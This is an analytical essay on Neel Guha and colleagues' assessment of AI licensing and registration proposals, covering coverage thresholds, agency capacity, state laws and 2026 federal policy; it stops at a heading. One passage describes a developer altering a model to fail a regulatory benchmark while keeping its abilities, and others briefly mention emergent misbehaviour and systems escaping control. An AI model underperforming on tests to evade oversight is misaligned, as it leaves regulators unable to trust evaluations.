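# Neel Guha's assessment of AI licensing and registration regimes

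## The article and the proposals it examines

Neel Guha is a computer scientist and legal scholar who studies what artificial intelligence means for courts and regulators. He earned a law degree from Stanford in 2026 and joined Columbia Law School as an associate professor on July 1 of that year, while still finishing a doctorate in computer science at Stanford. Columbia says in its profile *Neel Guha* that his early writing on how to report harms from advanced AI models has influenced current policy.

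In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and nine co-authors ask whether the US government could run a registration or licensing regime for advanced AI, and whether such a regime would reduce the harm that prompted it. They ask the same questions about public disclosure and auditing. Guha's CV lists him and Lawrence, both Stanford students in 2023, as equal leads. Their co-authors include the computer scientists Percy Liang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, the law professor Daniel Ho, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court.

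The group received comments on the work at the *George Washington Law Review*'s symposium in 2023. By that November, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) had summarized it for policymakers in a brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. The law review published the full text in December 2024. Most of the proposals the article examines therefore date from 2023, as do most of the models it considers.

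### Registration, licensing and the line between them

Guha and colleagues use "registration" to mean a requirement that those who build or deploy qualifying AI systems give government regulators information about the systems, sometimes backed by a ban on unregistered ones. One of their examples from outside AI is the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Anyone who agrees to act in the United States for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days and before starting the covered work, but does not need the Department to approve the principal. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison, a fine of $250,000, or both.

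Under a licensing regime, an activity is illegal until a government body has reviewed the applicant and given permission. For example, a company that wants to sell a new vaccine must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extensive information about the product, the manufacturer, the laboratory and clinical studies, and the draft label. The agency then reviews the file and, in some cases, inspects the manufacturer. This kind of review, which a product must pass before release, is called premarket approval.

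Guha and his co-authors admit that the distinction between licensing and registration is often blurry, because a regime's name does not determine what officials may do with a filing. Pesticide makers "register" their products with the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency weighs costs and benefits before allowing a product. The FDA requires every maker of medical devices to register, and makers of riskier devices may also need approval. A paperwork requirement can also cost so much that only a few firms can meet it, which makes it work as a licence or a partial ban, whatever its legal name. The main thing to check in an AI proposal is whether officials can refuse or withdraw permission, and on what grounds.

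### The case for licensing

Calls for both regimes multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should set safety standards for AI, require independent audits and create an agency to license advanced systems. Senator Lindsey Graham said at the hearing that he wanted "an agency that issues a license and can take it away".

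The most developed argument came from Markus Anderljung and a large group of co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The paper defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It argues that society does not let a company sell a drug widely before checking whether it harms people. Similarly, if some AI models carry risks above a high threshold of severity, the developer should have to show that it meets safety standards before it receives a licence to deploy them widely.

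Anderljung and his co-authors then asked whether control at the point of release comes too late. Someone might steal or leak a model from the laboratory, or a small trial release might put it into circulation. A developer might also never release the model, and instead use it in-house to produce intellectual property that it distributes by other means, in which case a deployment licence would never apply. They therefore argued that a licence to develop frontier models might be necessary too. Its conditions could include protection against theft, a risk assessment before each large training run, and a register of incidents.

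Two Senate proposals set out how licensing would work. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would require companies working on "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" or on models for high-risk situations to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence from it. Licensees would have to run programmes for risk management, data governance, testing before deployment and incident reporting, and submit to audits. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Graham had introduced a bill in July that tied the licence to the company instead of the model. A new commission would license "dominant" platforms, including those offering generative AI, and would measure dominance by monthly users and annual sales. Senior executives would certify each year that the company had met many duties, from protecting privacy to limiting anticompetitive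 conduct.

Guha and colleagues fairly state the long-standing case for these schemes. Licensing suits activities in which the people at risk cannot judge the danger. A patient cannot tell in advance whether an unlicensed surgeon is competent, and a government has little reason to take the word of a company that runs a nuclear fuel plant. Licensing requires the party with the information to prove that it meets a standard, and the threat of losing the licence gives that party a reason to keep meeting it. Some AI developers had already accepted part of this reasoning. In September 2023 Anthropic pledged not to deploy models that showed potential for catastrophic misuse, and compared its approach to the safety testing of cars and aircraft before sale. Guha and colleagues remark that such a pledge could easily become a licensing regime if outside verification were added.

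### The case for a registry

A registry would require much less of developers than licensing. In July 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models. Cuéllar also co-wrote the article that examines their proposal.

Hadfield (2026) has since restated the case at greater length in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Her premise is that a state cannot regulate what it cannot see. She borrows the word "legibility" from the political scientist James Scott for the way states come to know land, people and companies through official records. She finds it striking that the United States keeps such records for cars, medical devices, pesticides and securities offerings but has none specifically for AI, while China registers algorithms and chatbots.

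Hadfield argues that earlier AI did not need its own registry because it came inside a product or process with a known owner. If a bank used a credit-scoring tool, for example, regulators could deal with the bank. General-purpose models, by contrast, have open-ended uses, so there is a case for regulating the underlying technology directly, as governments do with electricity. Nobody can yet fully explain why these models behave as they do. Hadfield cites the finding that a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure computer code also began to suggest murder when giving marital advice. A few private companies hold most of the existing knowledge about the models and protect it as trade secrets. A government can buy a car and crash-test it, or read a patent, but outside researchers cannot rebuild a frontier model to see how it works.

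Under the 2023 plan, a developer would tell the registry the model's parameter count, the amount of computing power and data used to train it, the sources of that data, the tests the developer had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The government would keep the filing confidential, and the model would not have to pass any test. Hadfield and her co-authors suggested a starting threshold just above GPT-4, OpenAI's largest model at the time. Hadfield says explicitly that the threshold marks the limit of the government's knowledge, and she does not claim that danger begins there.

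Enforcement would fall partly on commercial buyers, who would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do if they fail to check that a new hire is allowed to work in the country. This would spread the monitoring across the market and reach foreign developers who want American customers.

This plan is attractive because it doesn't depend on first settling the argument about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, think AI poses an existential danger, while LeCun thinks the fear is ridiculous. A registry would give officials their own evidence for judging the risk.

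Hadfield notes that the registry would give officials an "off-switch", a strong power in an otherwise modest proposal. Buyers would have to check a model's status continually, so officials could quickly halt its deployment by suspending its registration. Since every commercial sale would depend on registration, the government would have much of a licensor's power, even if it used that power only after release. Hadfield's precedents also blur the distinction between registration and licensing, since they include pesticide registration, which Guha and his co-authors class as licensing under another name. Whether the registry remained a light form of regulation would depend on the grounds for suspension, which have not yet been written.

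Hadfield also wants to register AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks for a user with little supervision, so that someone with a legal claim can find out who is responsible for what the agent does. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also propose that the government set the outcomes it wants and license competing private regulators, which would write and apply the technical rules for the developers that hire them.

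### The test of feasibility and alignment

The title of the Guha article borrows the term "alignment problem" from AI safety, where it refers to the worry that an AI system's goals may not match those of people. Guha and his co-authors apply the term to regulation. They want legislators to know, before they act, whether compliance is possible and whether it would materially reduce the harm at a reasonable cost.

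Whether compliance is possible depends on technical and institutional feasibility. A rule is technically feasible if there are agreed technical methods for doing what it requires. A law requiring developers to watermark AI-written text, for example, would face a dispute over whether anyone can do so reliably. A rule is institutionally feasible if the government has the staff, expertise and authority to carry it out. Guha and colleagues deliberately leave out political feasibility, meaning whether Congress would pass the law. They grant that real statutes are often imperfect because legislators had to compromise, so a scheme they criticize may still be the best one available.

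Misalignment also takes two forms, named after the layout of a table in the article. Each column of the table runs from a public value, through a regulatory objective, down to the resulting behaviour. Misalignment is vertical when the steps within a column fail to connect, so that a rule does not reduce the harm it was written to address. It is horizontal when one column interferes with another, so that a rule serves one value at the expense of a second. For example, privacy law requires federal agencies to collect as little personal data as they can, but a presidential order required them to check their programmes for racial disparities. Twenty-one of twenty-five agencies cited data problems that impeded the checks.

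The main example of vertical misalignment is biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which named four viruses that could cause a pandemic and gave guidance on obtaining them. The researchers who ran it concluded that language models would make such agents widely accessible. Guha and his co-authors compared the chatbots' answers with Wikipedia articles and found the same four viruses there. They infer that restricting language models might do little to reduce the danger, and that closer control of laboratories and of companies that synthesise DNA might achieve more.

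The comparison with Wikipedia supports less than they use it to argue. It works well for the names of the viruses, but the MIT researchers also reported detailed protocols and help with troubleshooting, which the Wikipedia passages don't contain. It also covers the chatbots of mid-2023, so it provides little evidence about the far stronger models of 2026. It is still right to ask, before licensing a model, how much it adds to what a person could already do, but the answer has to be worked out again for each generation of models. The case for controlling laboratories weakens the case for controlling models only if the two compete for the same money and attention.

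In the article, Guha and colleagues warn against rushing into "heavy regulation of AI writ large" before anyone has checked that the rules fit their purpose. In their 2023 brief, they say outright that there is a role for reasonable government action. They criticize all four tools they examine, some more than others.

The co-authors are more critical of licensing than of registration. Deciding which systems to cover is difficult under both regimes, but licensing also involves the difficulty of writing standards in advance for models that have no fixed use. They say that such obstacles "may make it nearly impossible" for licensing to reduce the risks of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. They also expect licensing to harm competition and openness more than registration would. They base these forecasts largely on other fields, such as medicines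 and licensed occupations, because the United States had no licensing regime for general-purpose AI to study.

Guha and his co-authors say that registration, on its own, is best suited to filling gaps in what regulators know, and that its value is clearest when the information feeds a decision the government has to make. It would also give each model an official identity. Without one, a regulator who receives two reports of harm may be unable to tell whether they concern the same system, or which developer to call. They cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register, and think AI developers might likewise improve their internal checks. But they warn that much public knowledge of large models comes from academic and open-source work, and that a registry that burdened those researchers could reduce what everyone knows. The 2023 brief therefore favours "lightweight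 registration" as a companion to incident reporting. This is close to what Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly had proposed, but without the off-switch.

### Federal policy after June 2026

US federal policy has adopted neither regime. As Hadfield recounts, President Biden's order of October 2023 made developers tell the government when they were training a model above a set size, and the Trump administration repealed it in January 2025. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, relies on cooperation. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations, and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model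 for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The agencies had until August 1 to design this framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Google and Microsoft had agreed to share models for national security purposes a month before the signing, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reported. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause controls how agencies may read the section but does not bind Congress, where, Pillsbury noted, a bipartisan draft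 of a federal AI framework was already circulating.

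## Whether regulators can say which systems are covered

The executive order of June 2026 leaves one official to decide which models are covered, which can work while participation is voluntary. Under a mandatory regime, a developer that skips registration or releases a model without a licence breaks the law, so developers need to know in advance whether the rule applies. Guha and colleagues treat this as a condition of technical feasibility. If officials cannot say which systems must be registered, they cannot pursue developers that fail to register them, and if the test is subjective, they will enforce it unevenly.

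Many of the proposals they examined would cover only sufficiently advanced models, as judged by dangerous capabilities, the computing power used in training, or scores on public tests. Others would cover any system used in a high-risk field such as law enforcement. Each criterion can include harmless systems or exclude the ones that worried legislators, and most can do both.

### Capabilities and benchmark scores

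Advocates of licensing care about dangerous capabilities, and Anderljung and his co-authors based their definition of a frontier model on them. But Guha and colleagues note that machine-learning research has no agreed method for quantifying a property such as catastrophic risk, so a regulator would have no standard figure for judging a model.

A model can also gain capabilities after a regulator has judged it exempt. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and can strengthen it in one field. Prompting changes only the input, but a model that fails a problem when asked for the answer outright may solve it when the prompt leads it through the reasoning step by step. Tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code make up for things the model does badly alone. Testing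 before release shows only what the testers got the model to do with the methods they had. Someone may later find a better prompt or connect the model to other software, and so make it capable enough to be regulated without changing its parameters.

Regulators could define which models are covered by their scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. One draft bill of 2024 would have covered models that scored at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. But developers train large models on much of the public web, which may include the questions and answers, so a weak model can score well from memory. Guha and colleagues warn that a developer could avoid the rule by subtly altering a strong model so that it fails the test but keeps its abilities.

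They compare such evasion with Nvidia's response to US export controls on powerful chips, which was to design slower chips for China that fell below the limit. Regulators have to judge whether such a move defeats the rule or fulfils it. The export controls achieved part of their purpose because the new chips really were slower, whereas a model trained to fail a test may be as dangerous as before.

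### Field of use

A rule based on the field of use doesn't require regulators to measure capability. The EU AI Act, for example, provides for a database of AI systems in listed high-risk areas. But officials still have to distinguish AI from ordinary software that does similar work. Hospitals have long used programs that help doctors make decisions, and no clear boundary separates these from newer AI. A broad definition of AI would bring many harmless tools into the register.

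Such a rule can also miss general-purpose models, which don't belong to any field until someone uses them. Nvidia and IBM had suggested leaving airline AI to airline regulators, medical AI to medical regulators, and so on. The Center for AI Policy objected in *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) that this would not deal with misuse across many fields, very rapid progress, or systems that escape human control. The group, which also drafted the SAT rule, wanted a central regulator instead.

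Guha has since worked alone on a paper called *Designing Application-Specific AI Regulation*. His CV lists it among works in progress and preprints, and he presented it at law schools and conferences between January 2025 and February 2026.

### Training compute

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The article is slightly misleading here because it expands FLOPS as "floating-point operations per second", which measures hardware speed. The thresholds count total operations, however long the training takes.

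President Biden's 2023 executive order used both quantities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes its thresholds as 10²⁶ operations for a model and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for a data centre. A data centre running at that rate would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the model threshold.

For a model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is:

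training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to process each token, and the training procedure performs about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Take, purely as an illustration, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the number of tokens that Caputo gives for leading models in early 2025:

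6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This model would fall just under a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU AI Act. Training it on 24 trillion tokens would take it just over, though its abilities need not change in any particular way at that point. Fine-tuning it on a further 10 billion tokens would add only 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the original total, even if it gave the model a dangerous skill, and better prompts and tools would add no training operations.

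Guha and colleagues' main objection is that better methods let small models do what only large ones could do before, so regulators might have to keep lowering the threshold. They would have to if the threshold marked a fixed level of danger. But Hadfield's threshold marks the limit of the government's knowledge, so it would have to rise as that knowledge grew, or the registry would fill up with familiar models.

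Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses after training. Caputo points out that developers had begun to get better results by having models reason at length before answering, and a training threshold does not obviously count those operations. His legal point about reasoning does not depend on his further view that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, might be running out of useful data, which he acknowledged others disputed.

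### Standards and updates under a licence

Choosing which models to cover is harder for licensing than for registration. Because a licence is a heavier burden, most proposals would license fewer models than they would register, so officials would have to identify the risky models more precisely with the same poor measures.

Regulators would also have to specify, often in advance, what a model must do to pass. Guha and colleagues compare this with crash tests, which work because engineers copy the collisions that happen on real roads. Even in crash testing, the choice of test matters. Crash dummies modelled on male bodies may help to explain why cars protect women less well. Foundation models have no equivalent set of real conditions for a test to copy, because developers build them without one task in mind and may not know the full range of uses when the model is finished.

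This objection applies fully to a licence meant to certify that a model is safe or fair in general. It is weaker against a licence that targets a few severe hazards, because testers can check how well a model breaks into computer systems without listing everything else people will do with it.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose another way to deal with the missing standards. Regulators would begin with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and closely watch how developers comply. The rules would probably become more specific as regulators gained expertise. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safety methods, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed requirements. They accept that principles give companies less certainty and cost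 more to enforce.

Guha and colleagues warn that if Congress enacts only principles, companies and agencies will decide how to trade one goal against another, and the companies have a stake in the answer. But they concede that disagreement over details might lead Congress to do nothing. Broad principles seem easier to defend for a reporting duty than for a licence, because if an agency rejects a model, the applicant can fairly ask which requirement it failed.

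Regulators also have to say which updates to a model need a new licence. Developers change models after release to fix faults and keep up with new conditions, and these changes can alter a model's behaviour or expose it to new attacks. If too many updates need a new licence, repairs are delayed while they wait for approval, but if too few do, the licence may no longer match the model in use. The FDA has begun to explore approving some planned changes to medical devices in advance.

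New York already has a milder version of the problem. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and for any "substantially modified version", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer that wrongly decides that a change isn't substantial would fail to publish a required report, whereas under a licensing law the same mistake would mean running a model illegally.

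Guha and colleagues suggest running trials in regulatory sandboxes before any licensing regime begins. In a sandbox, a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision before releasing it. EU regulators had already proposed sandboxes for AI. Pilots in financial technology had informed later rules, improved communication between firms and officials, and encouraged innovation. A sandbox would give officials practice with the models and some evidence to use in writing standards. It would help less with uses that appear only after millions of people have the model.

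### Whether the covered models cause the harm

Even if officials could draw the line where they wanted, the danger might not come from the models above it. Guha and colleagues' argument from vertical misalignment rests mainly on biological and chemical weapons. Besides comparing chatbots with Wikipedia, they cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers ran a drug-discovery model on their own server. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX. Rules written for large language models would not have covered it, because it was not one.

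They ask whether open models, laboratories able to make pathogens, or suppliers of the raw materials would be most numerous by 2025. If models are, the laboratories and suppliers may be easier to control. They propose investigating gene-synthesis companies outside the industry consortium whose members screen orders. By the same reasoning, they argue that a general carbon tax would fit the harm to the climate better than a tax on AI computing. They allow that the risk could conceivably justify some restrictions on future versions of the most advanced models.

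The article opens with a parallel from 2010, when the announcement of a synthetic life form led to a congressional hearing and fears of home-made plagues. A later study by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics. The episode is a fair warning against legislating in a panic, but it has little bearing on AI, where the worry is that the technology itself will supply the expertise those amateurs lacked.

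Much of the factual support for the mismatch argument is now dated. Guha and colleagues based their claim that small models were matching large ones on examples such as Alpaca, a small model that a Stanford group including Percy Liang built in 2023, and a company's claim to have equalled GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, with far less computation. These examples showed that reaching a given level of performance required fewer resources than before, but not that small models could keep up with the best models.

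Both trends have continued. Older abilities have become cheap, while the strongest models have moved further ahead and still come from a few well-funded companies. The general-purpose models of 2026 also do work in biology and computer security that goes well beyond repeating facts from an encyclopedia.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that were to use it to secure their software. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. This is much closer to the situation that advocates of licensing had in mind, because the worrying ability appeared in one of the most advanced models. It also suggests that a developer can judge some dangerous capabilities before general release, at least in computer security. There is still a case for controlling laboratories, but it now gives little reason to think that frontier models are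 the wrong target.

### Filters, updated thresholds and developer-based triggers

Six of the article's eleven authors later helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) for California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The report accepts many of the criticisms of compute thresholds. It concludes that legislators should not rely on training compute alone, and that it may work best as "an initial filter", an easy way to find developers who deserve a closer look.

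Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Test results are available only once the model exists, and the number of users is known only after release. This matters for the licence to develop frontier models that Anderljung and his co-authors proposed, because officials would have to grant it before training.

Officials who use a filter can dismiss a harmless large model after examining it, but they will miss a dangerous small one because the filter excludes it from examination. Bommasani and colleagues themselves list QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, among the frontier models of March 2025. With 32 billion parameters and an assumed 15 trillion training tokens, again only for illustration, the formula gives about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU threshold.

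They therefore want regulators to be able to replace the metric as well as revise the number, and EU law allows this. As Caputo explains, the AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if evaluations show high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission decides that it has them. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to belong in this class, and the Commission must keep the criteria up to date.

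The Commission may also consider a model's size, energy consumption, benchmark results and reach, for instance whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert it to risky models that the numerical thresholds miss. These provisions answer the objection about small models in principle, but Caputo expects the compute figure to matter more in practice than its formal status as a presumption implies, because the EU's AI Office has too few resources to evaluate every candidate.

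California and New York have simpler definitions. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. In New York the model must also be a foundation model, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a range of tasks. The text published by the New York State Senate also covers a developer that has only started a training run, if it intends to exceed the threshold. Both states count later fine-tuning toward the total, Davis Polk notes, but fine-tuning usually takes so few operations that this closes little of the gap.

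New York's original act also covered some distilled models, meaning smaller models trained on a larger model's output to give them similar capabilities. California's law has no explicit clause covering distilled models, according to a comparison on Mondaq, and New York's amended definition follows California's.

Both states reserve the heaviest duties for large developers. New York first defined these as developers that had spent over $100 million on computing in total, including over $5 million on one frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act instead defines them as developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that California uses the same figure. Officials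 can check revenue easily, and it does not change each time the company updates a model.

Revenue does not measure what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic thresholds based on the developer, because small companies can build influential and risky models, as China's DeepSeek did. Such thresholds may also catch large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. California and New York avoid catching those firms by applying the revenue test only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold. But a new laboratory with a powerful model and little revenue would still escape the heaviest duties. Guha and colleagues made a similar objection to Warren and Graham's bill, which would have required licenses only from companies that were already dominant, noting that OpenAI was relatively obscure until it released ChatGPT.

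## Whether agencies could run the regime

Guha and colleagues think registration is harder than it looks because officials have to check the filings and act on what they find. Developers can file false statements, and officials may need an in-depth audit to verify claims about training data or safety tests. They may lack the legal authority or the staff to inspect the model.

The federal government has had trouble listing even its own AI. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish inventories of the AI they used, and the smaller agencies struggled to comply.

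### Whether developers would file honestly

Sponsors of clinical trials must record their results in a federal database and can be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late. Guha and colleagues cite a study, reported in the journal *Science* in January 2020, which found that almost 55% of a sample of trials were in violation. Officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health had avoided punishing sponsors, despite calls to do so.

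The agencies here seem to have lacked will more than expertise, since outsiders could find the violations. Hiring more engineers would not fix the same reluctance at an agency running an AI registry. But a registry for the largest models would cover a few dozen companies at most, so a missing filing would be hard to overlook.

The evidence from hedge funds is more encouraging. Colleen Honigsberg, one of the article's eleven authors, found that misreporting fell among newly registered funds, which suggests that registration can change what a firm does even if officials don't verify every filing. But the parallel is limited, because an accountant can recompute a hedge fund's returns, while there is no agreed way to measure most of the risks an AI developer would describe. Registration would probably improve what developers report about computing power and data sources sooner than what they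 report about risks.

Guha and colleagues also borrow an idea from clinical trials. Regulators could require developers to register the data, measures and procedure for their safety tests before running them. They could then compare the results with the plan. This would take much less skill than repeating the tests, and it would make it harder for companies to report only favorable results.

### How many models would need filings

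Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, held over 120,000 of them by the article's count. Guha and colleagues warn that if even a small proportion had to be registered, the filings could overwhelm the agency. Officials would then catch fewer errors and might miss the filings that described the most serious risks.

One per cent of 120,000 is 1,200 filings. A register of every AI system used in health care or policing could easily reach that number, but a high compute threshold would cover only the largest models, and there are very few of those. In a list that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources used in AI, identified 33 public models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and 22 more that might have. It estimated that only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had taken more than 10²⁶, and it labels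 the Claude estimate speculative. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the group inferred many of the figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 suggest how fast the number of AI models above compute thresholds will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from investment, hardware and the number of notable models that developers publish each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) makes a similar projection through 2028.

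| Training operations | Date | Central forecast | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 30 models | About 10 to 80 | Epoch AI |
| Above 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 81 models | Up to 148 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| Above 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 165 models | 103 to 306 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| Above 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | 235 models | 61 to 528 | Epoch AI |

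The first row shows how many models are expected to meet New York and California's threshold when New York's amended act takes effect. The figure, about 30, is a fortieth of 1,200, and it is a running total rather than the number arriving each year. The argument from volume is therefore sound against a broad register but, for now, weak against a register of frontier models. It will get stronger if the threshold stays where it is. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to raise a fixed threshold over time or cope with a large number of models.

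These forecasts count new training runs but not versions that developers make by training an existing model further. Epoch AI, for example, counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. If a law required a separate filing for each version, 30 models with ten versions each would produce 300 filings. Anyone can fine-tune a large open model, so the law's treatment of modified versions may affect the workload more than the exact threshold does.

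The low numbers also depend on how few companies work at the frontier. Caputo thinks European regulators have implicitly relied on being able to follow a handful of leading developers and notice their new releases. If cheaper methods let many more companies produce frontier models, officials could no longer rely on a general sense of which models matter.

### Reviewing models under a licence

A licensing agency has to judge each application, so even 30 models could be a heavy workload. Guha and colleagues take the FDA as the best guide, because it already decides whether AI medical devices may go on sale. It authorised the first in 1995. Annual authorisations rose from 64 in 2018 to 221 in 2023, and the total had reached 950 by August 2024.

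An experienced agency can evidently increase its output a good deal. But the article describes all these devices as approved, when most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That route would be of little use for frontier models, because regulators worry about what a new model can do that earlier ones could not.

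The FDA's way of handling updates may not carry over to general-purpose models either. Medical AI can become less accurate over time, or when a hospital uses it on patients unlike those in the training data. A maker can describe limited future updates in a predetermined change control plan, submitted with its first application, and make them later without applying again. The plan does not cover a move to a new setting or patient population. General-purpose models move into new settings all the time as customers find new uses for them. Guha and colleagues accept that the right amount of flexibility will differ between fields and that nobody yet knows how to set it.

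Review also takes time. The FDA's median review of a new drug took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, though the figures are not exactly comparable because the earlier one includes priority applications. Advocates of licensing can attribute part of the improvement to funding, since Congress let the agency charge drug makers fees from 1992 and use them to hire more reviewers. But researchers have also found that the FDA came to rely on weaker evidence, which Guha and colleagues note may explain some of the time saved. Ten months would still be very slow for AI, where companies often replace their leading models within a year. An agency could go faster by testing only for a few severe hazards, but it would then be certifying much less than a drug regulator does.

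Before licensing could start, the government would need an agency, eligibility criteria and standards for testing. Guha and colleagues estimated in their 2023 brief that these would take months, if not years, to establish. Renewals would add work later, particularly if licences expired quickly.

### Evasion and foreign developers

The export controls that led Nvidia to design slower chips target hardware because, Guha and colleagues explain, governments found exports of software so hard to track. AI models are software too, and once their parameters are public, anyone can copy them across a border. A developer that cannot get an American licence may also find it easier to work abroad. Guha and colleagues expect preventing this to be difficult even if allied countries adopt similar rules.

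Hadfield's penalties for buyers, which are also meant to reach foreign developers, would require a technical system that lets buyers confirm a model's registration is still valid, potentially each time their software calls the model. She leaves open whether a business that downloads an open model and runs it internally should have to check. Her plan gives legitimate companies a strong reason to comply, but it would do little about a criminal group that never intended to buy a licensed product.

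### Staff, access and independence

Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could recruit, train and keep enough experts to run a licensing regime. According to figures they cite, fewer than one per cent of people who completed a doctorate in AI went into public service in 2022. The Department of Justice listed one attorney in its programme on civil rights and AI and had asked for 24 full-time staff. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau intended to hire 25 technologists.

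The doctorate figure overstates the shortage for a small registry. If there are only a few dozen frontier models, a few dozen good specialists might be enough to read the filings and question the developers. Staffing eight agencies with teams of the same quality would be much harder.

Hadfield argues that a registry would help build the expertise that is in short supply. She wants the government to staff it with people who can learn from the filings, and she describes it as the "seed crystal" for any later agency that the evidence justifies. The registry's officials would see disclosures from every developer in the national market, which no single company sees. Fees could cover some of the cost, as they often do in other registration schemes.

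This reply is convincing for registration, because officials who are still learning can misread a filing without stopping anyone's work, and they can ask for more information. It is much less convincing for licensing, because an agency that doesn't yet understand the models has to choose between delaying them and approving them without good grounds.

Hadfield also concedes that hiring would solve only part of the problem, because the companies hold most of the knowledge. A government tester who can only send questions to a chatbot cannot learn how often real users ask similar questions, or be sure that the company has not changed the model since the test. Officials would need legal access to the models and to records of their use, and staff who can interpret both.

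The United States has built some of this capacity since 2023. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Caputo reports that it mostly evaluated models in partnership with the companies. Its successor is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

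NIST launched a platform for grading AI models in July. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it uses exclusive data, which should make it harder for a model to score well by remembering published answers. The centre has also drawn on outside expertise. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that Scale AI released DualChem in October, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry.

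The centre looks fragile. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as "tiny", with no permanent leader, and said that it had stopped publishing its research. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. In August the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

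These reports support the article's doubts about capacity and add a concern about independence, which the article raises mainly for private auditors. A centre that answers to the White House can still advise companies usefully. If it could also refuse licences, companies would have good reason to lobby the President's staff, and rejected applicants would have reason to suspect that politics had decided the case, even if the centre were well funded and technically skilled.

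### One regulator or eight

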